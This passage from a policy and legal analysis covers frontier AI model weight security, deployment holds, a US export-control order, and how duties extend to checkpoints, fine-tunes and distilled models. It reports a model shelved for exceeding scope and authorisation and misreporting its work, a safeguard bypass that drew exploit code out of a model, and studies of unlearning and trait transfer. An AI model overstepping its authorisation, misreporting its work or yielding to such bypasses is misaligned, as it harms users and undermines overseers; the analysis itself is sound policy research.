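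Staging is sensible for a model whose abilities grow as forecast, but it works badly for Heron, whose developer expected a less dangerous model and could have scheduled the stronger measures for later in good faith. The Code does not specify whether a stage becomes due when the model has the ability or when the company learns of it, and it sets no deadline for catching up. The Code bars a company from proceeding while a risk is unacceptable, which puts pressure on a company with a product to launch but hardly any on one that has left the weights in an archive. The archived weights still need protection, because the security duty lasts until the company publishes or securely deletes them.

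A model is exempt if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. There is little point in guarding a weaker model when thieves can get a stronger one free. But the Code refers only to capabilities in general, so a developer might wrongly claim the exemption for a model that is worse than a free one at most things but much better at breaking into computers.

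### Four ways to write the duty

A lawmaker who wants stronger security after a finding could set a deadline for the full upgrade, require immediate isolation, order deletion of any weights the developer can't secure, or require strong protection for every frontier model from the start. The table applies the invented 10% rate to Heron, assuming that isolation removes four-fifths of the risk and that weights stored at the higher security level have a 1% chance of being stolen each year.

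| Rule | Chance of theft before the finding | In the 90 days after it |
|---|---|---|
| Full upgrade within 90 days | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| Isolation within 3 days, full upgrade within 90 | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| Deletion after 3 days unless secured | 2.9% | 0.1% |
| Higher level from the first checkpoint | 0.3% | 0.2% |

A single deadline is easy to enforce but hard to set, because the tasks take such different amounts of time. Ninety days is far too long for cancelling permissions but not nearly enough for rebuilding a data centre. Separate deadlines would work better, with perhaps three days for access and isolation, a month for the inventory and log search, and an agreed timetable for hardware. Until the hardware work is finished, the developer would be allowed to use the model only under restrictions.

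Isolation provides most of the protection after the finding, and the developer can reverse it if the finding is wrong. Isolating a model still in training has few drawbacks. Isolating a model already on sale amounts to withdrawing it, because a computer with no internet connection can't serve customers. OpenAI took a middle course when it partially paused work on Astra.

Deletion reduces the risk more than isolation does, though only by half a percentage point in this example. If the finding against the model was mistaken, deletion would also destroy the evidence that could have shown this. It makes more sense for surplus checkpoints than for the last copy, and it could raise the question of compensation. Deletion still has a place in the law as a last resort, as it had in Anthropic's old policy, because a developer that can neither protect the weights nor isolate them has no other way to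 end the exposure.

Only strong protection from the start reduces the risk before the finding. Its drawback is cost, which depends heavily on whether the rule covers only storage or also use. Keeping idle checkpoints encrypted and offline is fairly cheap, but running a model for millions of customers at SL5 would require equipment that did not exist when RAND wrote its report. A reasonable rule would therefore require high-level security for every stored checkpoint above a compute threshold, and extend it to models in use once tests give cause for concern. This would leave a gap during training, when the cluster has to hold the weights in a usable form.

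### The nuclear regulator's backfit rule

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long had to decide when it may order improvements to plants that met every requirement when they were built. It calls such an order a backfit and regulates it under 10 CFR 50.109. At the start of 2025, before the Commission began a wholesale revision of its regulations, the rule normally allowed a backfit only if it would substantially increase the overall protection of the public and if that increase justified the direct and indirect costs for the plant. The staff had to set this out in a written analysis covering the change in risk, the cost of installation and downtime, and any new dangers from making the plant more complicated.

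Suppose a similar rule applied to Heron, and an emergency isolation order would cost the developer $100 million and lower the chance of theft in the 90 days after the finding by about two percentage points. If a theft would cause $10 billion in damage on average, the order would prevent about $200 million in expected damage and pass the cost test. With average damage of $1 billion, it would prevent only $20 million and fail. Nobody knows the reduction in risk or the average damage well, and a developer's lawyers would contest both estimates.

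The nuclear rule avoids this argument in the most serious cases. The Commission doesn't have to pass the cost test when a change is necessary for adequate protection of the public, when the Commission is defining or redefining what counts as adequate, or when a change is necessary to bring a plant into line with its licence, the Commission's rules or the operator's own written commitments. The Commission must order any backfit that is necessary for adequate protection, though cost may influence the choice between ways of achieving it. In an emergency, the Commission can act first and document its reasons afterwards.

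An AI law could use a capability threshold to mark where adequate protection begins. For models above the threshold, the regulator would order the required security level without weighing the cost. For models below it, the regulator would have to justify each upgrade. The exception for written commitments would also suit AI, since developers already publish security commitments for dangerous models. A developer that has promised SL4 for a model like Heron would have little basis for objecting that SL4 costs too much.

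An upgrade can take years even when it is exempt from the cost test. In March 2012, a year after the Fukushima accident, the Commission relied on the adequate protection exception to order US plants to prepare for a long loss of power and cooling, with a final deadline of December 31, 2016. The Commission also knew where every reactor was, because it licenses them all and they don't move. An AI regulator might not know how many copies of the weights exist, and missing one could make the rest of the work pointless, so it would first need the power to demand an inventory.

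### Anthropic's delay before its next model

In November 2026, Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January, partly to better protect its weights. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* describes highly restricted computing clusters the company has set up for training and running its most sensitive models. Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and is replacing outside software with its own. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said no security incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay.

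Anthropic is voluntarily adopting strong protection from the start, since it plans to have the clusters ready before the first checkpoint exists. It has accepted a six-week delay, which Amodei regards as substantial in a field where the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. According to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, he promised to extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. Business Today's *Why Anthropic is slowing down its next AI model* reports that smaller research projects are continuing in the meantime.

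The delay does less to protect the models Anthropic already has. Moving them to the restricted clusters makes them safer from then on but can't change how secure they were before. The figure of 18,000 issues is hard to interpret without knowing how serious they were or how many could have helped a thief reach the weights. Amodei said AI tools were finding flaws on this scale across the industry. If so, many companies have probably kept valuable weights on systems with more flaws than they knew about.

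*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay in which Amodei announced the delay, outlines legislation that would make some of this compulsory. As Mathur summarises it, companies would have to assess their security before training a frontier model or using it internally, and a regulator could block either step if the risk was unacceptable. The decision would then come while the developer could still improve its storage before putting anything dangerous in it. The assessment would still depend on a forecast of the model's capabilities, so it would need a wide margin for surprises.

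### Weights that anyone can download

None of this helps if the developer has already published the weights. RAND notes that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public, and the security duty under the *Code of Practice* ends at that point. If a better test in 2028 showed that a model published in 2027 could build cyberattacks unaided, the developer could remove its own download page and ask other sites to do the same. That would slow down new users, but people who already had the file would still have it, and any of them could put it back online.

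Once the weights are public, the law can still require the developer to warn the authorities and the owners of vulnerable systems, and to hold back stronger versions. It can't make the weights secret again, so any protection has to come before publication. The Code's examples of safety measures include not offering the weights for download initially and widening access gradually, which gives others time to find abilities the developer missed. A developer that plans to publish should also need stronger evidence that its model is below the threshold than one that keeps the weights to itself, because the latter can still respond if the tests missed something.

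## Delaying release and limiting access in the meantime

As long as a developer controls the weights, it can decide who uses the model and when. A deployment hold is a delay in releasing or using a model until it meets certain conditions. The developer may adopt the hold voluntarily, or a government may order it.

### The parts of a hold

A hold can stop further training, use by the developer's own staff, testing, release, or some mix of these. If Heron's developer delays only the release planned for August 16, nothing changes for nine weeks after the June finding. Staff keep using Heron to write code, and engineers keep training it. That training could make Heron more dangerous while the safeguards team is still working on the June version. Testing should nearly always continue, because without it nobody can discover that the finding was wrong or that a new safeguard works.

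The developer also has to decide who keeps access. Testers and the people building safeguards need it. If the model can attack computers, there is a good case for also giving access to the people who defend them, since they can find flaws before an attacker does. The case is weaker for a model that can help design a biological weapon, because a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software patch.

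The hold could end on a set date, or after a better test result, a finished safeguard or a security upgrade. Outsiders can verify that a filter stops 99% of a fixed set of attacks, but not that a company has become confident. A developer loses money every day the hold lasts and a government agency doesn't, so a developer deciding when to end it will tend to do so too early, and an agency too late. A compulsory review date helps with slow agencies, because without one an order stays in force even after the reason for it has gone.

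### Early access for defenders

Anthropic held back only the general release of Claude Mythos Preview, citing the large increase in the model's capabilities. On April 7, 2026, it gave access to partners in a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, with Anthropic covering up to $100 million of use.

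By June 2, these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, including some in power, water and health care, based in over 15 countries. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

However, Anthropic says the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching the flaws the models find, so a head start helps defenders only as fast as they can install patches. Two hundred organisations is also a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic estimates will probably need such tools. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

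Anthropic tied wider access to safeguards that could prevent misuse of the model's cyber abilities. On June 2, it wrote that to its knowledge no developer had built them yet. A week later, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. By then it had made the safeguards strong, but not precise. Fable 5 runs with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block dangerous requests along with many harmless ones. Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of trusted Glasswing partners.

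Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that requests range from plainly benign to plainly harmful, and that the company set the classifiers to start blocking well inside the benign range, leaving a safety margin. Someone who slightly fools the classifiers gets answers only to requests within that margin, and those answers are very unlikely to help an attacker. Anthropic worries most about a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. As of June 30, it knew of none for Fable 5.

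Offering two products largely answers the objection that holding back a model deprives people of useful tools. The public gets the model's other abilities at once, and vetted defenders get the dangerous one. But the split protects only against misuse by customers. Both products use the same underlying model, so a thief could get it by copying the weights behind either one.

Google also started with defenders, giving Gemini 4 Argon to selected cybersecurity partners through its Fairwind Program on September 30, 2026. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that Google vets the organisations, limits access to approved teams, and forbids partners to resell or share it. Google's product lead for Gemini said that starting this way gave the company more confidence and got the model to defenders as soon as possible, according to Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4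 Argon Unveiled*.

Google had announced no date for general release, but about two weeks later it opened Argon to paying customers. CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses* reports that vetted defenders get a version without the cyber guardrails and that Google would add hundreds of partners to the programme. This gave Google the same arrangement as Anthropic. Google was also trying to catch up after months of delays, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it ended the hold because the safeguards were finished or because of commercial pressure.

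OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved, not because it had a dangerous skill. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it reported its work to users, according to KBC. A model can be unfit for release on these grounds while below every capability threshold, so a law that allowed release to be delayed only after a capability finding would not cover it. Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute welcomed OpenAI's decision but told reporters that independent, government-approved regulators should also monitor and verify safety.

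### The order of June 12, 2026

The US order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline was a much harsher hold. It followed a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 past its safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The bypass revealed no new capability, because Anthropic had already announced what the underlying model could do.

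According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that "until further notice" Anthropic needed an individual licence to export either model to any destination or provide it to any "foreign person", wherever located. The requirement covered foreign employees of US companies. Americans lost access too because Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

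The two sides disagree about what happened beforehand. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated the bypass, and that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents his account alongside the company's. Sacks also said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and described the order as a reluctant last resort. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who said the administration had tried unsuccessfully to get Anthropic to pause the release.

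In July, Jeffrey Kessler defended the order before a House committee. He runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports for the Commerce Department. Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call", after reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised the problem with the White House. S&P Global (2026) reports that he attributed the order to the government's own evaluation of the risks. He pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also part of the department, for such assessments.

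Anthropic later named weaker models that had found the same flaws when it tested them, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If these results are right, then even with Fable 5 offline, attackers could use other models to do everything the bypass had let them do.

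The government could answer that the bypass mattered even if the request was harmless, because classifiers that fail on a harmless request might also fail on a worse one. Anthropic itself says the model that Fable 5's classifiers guard can find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. The strength of this argument depends on whether the technique works more widely, and Anthropic says it never got past the safety margin. The company also says that researchers at CAISI, the body Kessler pointed to, tested both the new safeguards and the old ones that had supposedly failed, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

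It's even harder to explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Only vetted partners could use that model, and it already had fewer safeguards, so finding a way around Fable 5's classifiers revealed nothing new about Mythos 5.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. On June 26, Lutnick let Mythos 5 return for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. In the letter, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

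The order was badly designed as a hold because it had no review date and no stated condition for ending it. Rozenshtein also points out that barring a developer's foreign employees can shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of proportionate remedies and of a standard process for evaluating such risks. Without these, the government is left with emergency export controls and private pressure.

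Defenders were among those who lost access. In an open letter, security leaders including Alex Stamos said the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a researcher who reviewed the findings and thought the questions put to the model were ones that "normal defenders would ask AI". Allies lost access too. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Outside the administration, Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, agreed with the order and called the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning", according to the law firm Steptoe.

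### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for something. Such letters take effect immediately, without the public comment that a general rule would require. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the department has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never this broadly.

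Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cites. The first, 15 CFR 744.22, concerns military-intelligence uses by users from particular countries, such as Russia and China, but the order applied to foreigners from every country. The second, 50 USC 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

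Even if these provisions cover the models, Commerce still has to show that using one over the internet is an export. US rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). Someone who receives a copy of the weights has clearly received the technology, but a Fable 5 user receives only answers to prompts and never sees the weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and it has classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

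Commerce could argue that access gradually gives the technology away, because users can train a rival model on the answers. The deemed-export rule weakens that argument, because it excludes compiled software even though a skilled person can work backwards from it to the source code. Rozenshtein also considers whether a detailed answer about building a cyber weapon might itself count as technology, which export law defines as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. That theory would support a rule about certain answers much better than a ban on all foreign use. He also notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill extending export law to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the law already covered it.

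Rozenshtein finds the government's authority plausible on its face, while the *Harvard Law Review* essay calls the legal backing novel and uncertain. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23, one week before the department lifted it.

Four members of the House, two from each party, had already asked Lutnick whether other models had the same ability, whether the department had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem, what would lift the order, and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Kessler testified that the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences but don't have to approve an "is informed" letter.

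He also said that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in Executive Order 14409. That makes the order's scheme for giving the government access to models before release much less voluntary than its text suggests. Later in June, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners, reportedly at the government's request. According to Axios, OpenAI said such reviews were not sustainable.

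### What the European Commission can stop

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission may request that a developer restrict a general-purpose model's availability on the market, withdraw the model or recall it. It may also request measures to reduce a risk if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A developer that refuses can be fined under Article 101 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

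Before making a request, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. Under a procedure like this, Anthropic could have committed to building its new classifier while Fable 5 stayed on sale.

The Commission's power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model probably doesn't apply to Heron before August 16. All three measures concern supply to customers, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But Recital 97 in the preamble, which exempts some models that companies use only for internal processes, says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The Commission might therefore request safeguards for Heron before its release, since Article 93 doesn't limit that power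 to models on the market. An order to stop using Heron internally would be much harder to defend.

Giving even a few European partners access would change this. Under the Act, a company makes a model available if it supplies the model for use in the EU in the course of business, even for free. A programme like Glasswing would probably bring Heron within the Commission's reach as soon as the first European partner joined, unless that partner were only helping to test Heron.

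### Proposals for a blocking power

Days before Lutnick's letter, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found its risks unacceptable. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, published the same month, sets out options for such a power. Anthropic would let an agency act in several situations:

- the developer has not completed or published a required assessment
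- the outside evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards working

The agency could then seek fines or a ban on deploying further models until the developer fixed the problem. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on a model already in use.

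The framework also offers ways to prevent arbitrary orders. The agency might have to sue for each remedy. In an emergency it could issue a provisional order, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The agency would also have to hold equally capable models to the same standard, so if GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws as Fable 5, Commerce would have had to explain why GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. These safeguards matter because Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order.

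Another option, forbidding the agency to act on its own assessment of the risk, goes too far. It would make more sense to let the agency rely on its own tests if it shows them to the developer and to a court. Suppose Heron's developer and its evaluator both miss the cyberattack ability, and a government laboratory finds it two weeks before launch. Under the ban, the agency would have to let the launch go ahead unless it could fault the evaluation itself.

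A government that wants to act on a safeguard failure also needs some measure of how bad the failure is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic is drafting a scale that scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how easily someone can turn it into a real attack
- how easily someone can discover or obtain it

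The bypass Amazon reported would score low on the first criterion if weaker models could do the same. Companies benefit from a lenient scale, so a regulator shouldn't simply adopt theirs. But with a published scale, officials would at least have to say which criterion a model had failed.

The legislation that Amodei outlined in November would extend the blocking power to training and internal use, subject to a well-defined administrative process. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports the power because he thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits. But he doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so undeveloped. According to the blog TheZvi, an unwilling company could also easily game the assessments that would inform these decisions.

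### Internal use and waiting periods

A developer that delays a model's release can still use the model internally. An Anthropic risk report says the company's staff used Mythos Preview heavily for coding, generating data and other tasks. Thousands of Google employees were using Argon before the public could. Chatham House argues more generally that restricting models immediately before release doesn't slow frontier development. Internal use is most worrying when a model helps build its successor, because development could speed up before anyone understands the model doing the work.

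Amodei proposes a waiting period of an initial 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. An agency could extend the period substantially. If the wait started when Heron's pre-training ended, on March 28, a 60-day wait would end on May 27, 18 days before the finding. A 90-day wait would end on June 26, 12 days after the finding, so the developer would know what Heron could do before using it to work on its successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. For Heron, that would end on April 11, the day before the engineer sees it break into the practice server.

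Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, has modelled how much these measures would slow AI development. If the 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and applied to every incremental improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. Anthropic's 14 days, if the company kept to them throughout, would delay it by about two weeks. Anthropic's six-week postponement of pre-training would delay it by only two or three days, since other research continues, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The distributions are very wide, so the estimates are more useful for comparing the measures than as individual figures.

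Someone would have to decide which uses count as improving a future model. Writing its training code clearly counts and fixing payroll software doesn't, but designing a better safety test might. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that auditors could learn to make these distinctions, though there might be no exceptions for safety work if those proved too easy to exploit. It proposes that, for AI research, companies use only models that finished training about nine months earlier. This would avoid arguments over whether a new model is "significantly" more capable. It would also bar Heron from any AI research until late December 2027.

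### When one company stops and the others don't

A company that holds back a model alone can lose customers to companies that don't. OpenAI kept selling GPT-5.5 while Fable 5 was offline, and CEPA, a policy institute, argues that Chinese competitors gained ground. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that developers pause together. If a model failed an evaluation for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause certain work, and the other developers, once notified, would pause related work. They would resume after analysing the capability and putting adequate precautions in place.

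If such a scheme had applied to Astra, OpenAI's announcement of August 7 would have required Anthropic and Google to pause comparable work on cyber capabilities. Coming forward would have put OpenAI at less of a disadvantage, and developers in general would have less reason to avoid difficult tests. But competitors who agree to stop work may break competition law, even if they do it for safety. Each would also be tempted to continue quietly or, if it was behind, to announce a doubtful finding to make the leader stop.

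A statute could remove the first problem, and inspections could reduce the others. The AI Futures Project suggests that the government could order a temporary pause by requiring companies to spend all their computing power on answering outside customers' requests. Auditors could check this, and companies would keep earning money. An official would find it hard to use such a rule against one disfavoured company. However, the rule would stop harmless training as well as dangerous training, and it would stop safety research that needs computing power unless it exempted that research.

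None of these US rules would bind Chinese developers, but the AI Futures Project argues that a slower US frontier would leave Chinese companies with less capable models to distil or steal. Amodei wants to slow development but rejects a pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China, because he thinks the safety problems will take many years to solve, much longer than the US lead will last.

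Delaying a single model does much less harm than either of them has in mind. If the developer postponed Heron's launch from August 16 to October 16 to finish a second test and a new filter, a rival two months behind could catch up, but one six months behind could not.

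## Which checkpoints, fine-tunes and distilled models the duties cover

Postponing Heron's launch achieves little if the hold covers only the version due out on August 16. When the developer makes its finding in June, it also has some 200 checkpoints, several fine-tuned versions and perhaps a smaller model trained on Heron's answers. If a rule covers too few of these, the dangerous ability stays in use in the models left out, but an overly broad rule puts heavy duties on a hospital that later trains Heron to summarise patients' letters.

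### The family of one model

Most of Heron's relatives contain its weights or start from them. A distilled student is different, because its maker needs only Heron's answers.

| Relative | How somebody makes it | What it usually inherits |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Saves the weights before the tested version exists | Less ability, though more training can supply the rest |
| Later checkpoint | Continues the training | The ability, sometimes in a stronger form |
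| Fine-tune | Trains the finished model on a narrow set of examples | Nearly all abilities, but not always the refusals |
| Merged model | Averages or combines the weights of several models | A mixture that is hard to predict without tests |
| Compressed copy | Stores each weight less precisely or removes some | Most abilities, in a smaller file |
| Distilled student | Trains another model on the answers | Skills that the answers display |
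| Version trained to lose the ability | Trains the model until it fails the dangerous tasks | Everything else, and often traces of the ability |

A rule that covers only a model's descendants would not cover its earlier checkpoints. Heron's week-eight checkpoint can't yet build cyberattacks unaided, but the week-nine checkpoint can. At the 2027 version's training speed, getting from one to the other takes another 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Few thieves could afford that much compute, but they might be able to give the week-eight checkpoint the same ability with far less by briefly training it on hacking alone.

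### Two versions of Mythos Preview

Later checkpoints can differ considerably from the tested one, even when they share its name. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human about 20 hours. The first checkpoint AISI tested completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. A newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10.

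Ten attempts is a small sample. With nine successes in all, the newer checkpoint would do at least this much better by luck about 18% of the time, even if the two were equally good. A second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", provides better evidence. No model had completed it before, and the newer checkpoint did so in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that its estimates of frontier models' capabilities can change meaningfully with later iterations of the same model.

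The shared name also confused outsiders. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* distinguishes an early internal checkpoint from a much stronger April version, which went to the partners in Project Glasswing. Epoch suggests that confusing the two helps explain why some people thought Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5. A regulator could make the same mistake if a test report gives only a product name. The report should identify the exact file by its digital fingerprint, and the developer should say how much it has trained the model since.

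### What a student learns from its teacher

Distillation can transfer a great deal of skill. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its reasoning model R1. One of these models, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on a 2024 American mathematics contest, compared with 79.8% for R1. The same small model scored only 47% when DeepSeek instead trained it by reinforcement learning, without R1's answers.

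This evidence comes from mathematics, where a program can check answers and discard the wrong ones. A distiller can filter exploit code in much the same way by running it. Biological work is harder to copy this way because a program can't verify a laboratory protocol.

Removing dangerous material from a teacher model's answers may not stop a student model trained on them from picking up the teacher's traits. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model to love owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Inspecting the training data therefore can't always establish what a student has picked up from a teacher with the same base model. The experiments transferred preferences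 and bad behaviour, not technical skills, so they don't show that a student could learn hacking from harmless text.

A student model may also lack its teacher's safeguards. Heron's classifiers stay on the developer's servers, so the student model's owner would have to build new ones.

### Whether a removed ability comes back

A developer might respond to a finding by training the model to lose the dangerous ability, a method called unlearning. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) made models unlearn a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and tested them on the others, which could not be guessed from the retraining. The models recovered 88% of their earlier accuracy, which shows that most of the information had still been in the weights.

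Keeping dangerous material out of the training data works better. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. The models resisted later training on up to 300 million tokens of such material. That is still a small attack, which by the usual formula takes 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 11 hours on one A100 chip at its rated speed. The models could also use the missing information if it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool.

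Filtering the training data can't help once a model has crossed a threshold, unless the developer retrains it from scratch. If the developer instead uses unlearning to remove the dangerous ability, a failed test for that ability is weak evidence that the model is safe. Testers should first try to restore the ability with a modest fine-tune before relying on the result. Pathogen regulators face a similar question about weakened strains.

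### Descent

The broadest test covers every model derived from a dangerous one until the derived model's owner shows that it is safe. California came close to adopting a version of this test with SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have regulated models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost above $100 million. The bill also applied to "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies with smaller fine-tunes. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

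Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on the duties. An earlier version of the bill, analysed by a California State Assembly committee, would have let a new state agency set the fine-tuning threshold from 2027. Its definition of post-training modification included giving a model tools or removing its safeguards. Another earlier draft, on LegiPlex, would have exempted developers who could rule out a hazardous capability in advance, but only for models that were not derivatives.

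Critics objected that a company that publishes weights can't control what other people do with them. The bill's supporters could answer that the company can at least test what a cheap fine-tune would do before it publishes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the large ones it regulated. His objection applies particularly to distilled models, which the bill didn't count as derivatives because they aren't copies of the original.

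The European Commission now treats everything a developer builds from the same large pre-training run as one model, both before and after release. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the model's lifecycle begins with that run. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) confirms that fine-tuning by the original developer never creates a new model. The two Mythos Preview checkpoints would therefore count as one model under European law, and Anthropic would have to keep assessing that model's risks as it changed.

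It is harder to say whether the duties cover a student model that the developer distils for itself. In its guidelines, the Commission reads "model" broadly because techniques such as distillation blur the boundary between models. But if the student had its own large pre-training run, the developer could argue that a separate lifecycle began with that run.

Duties that extend to models trained on another model's answers need a limit, because the public internet contains so much AI-written text that almost every new model has learned something from older ones. A workable rule would cover only developers who deliberately collected a particular model's answers, and perhaps only those who collected more than a stated amount.

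### Added compute

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model, and takes on a provider's duties, only if the modification causes a "significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other model.

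The Commission reasons that this much further training can be expected to change a model significantly, in ways the original provider can't reasonably foresee. It also wants to avoid burdening the many businesses that make small adjustments. It concedes that few modifications may currently reach the one-third threshold.

It's unclear whether a modifier who stays below the compute threshold can still become a provider. Under the guidelines, what matters is whether the model changed significantly, and compute is only an indicator of that. The European Commission could therefore argue that a tiny fine-tune that restores a dangerous skill also counts. But the Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than one-third of the original model's training compute. A modifier could reasonably rely on that, although neither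 document is legally binding.

California also counts compute from later training, but for a different purpose. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that this compute goes towards the state's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, so a developer can't stay below it by moving work from pre-training into post-training.

Under the same rule, any fine-tune of a frontier model is also a frontier model, however small the fine-tune is. But the person who made it is a frontier developer under SB 53 only if they have used, or intend to use, enough compute on the model to meet the threshold. The law therefore doesn't cover someone who fine-tunes a downloaded frontier model on a laptop, even a criminal who does it to remove the model's refusals.

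New York's original RAISE Act also covered smaller models trained on a frontier model or its output if they had similar capabilities, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the March 2026 amendment removed this clause.

Losing the clause matters less than it seems to, because it would not have covered a small company that distilled someone else's model. As Cooley describes the original law, its duties fell on large developers, which had spent more than $100 million in total on computing. The clause would have stopped these developers from escaping their duties by selling only distilled versions of their models.

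### Measured capability

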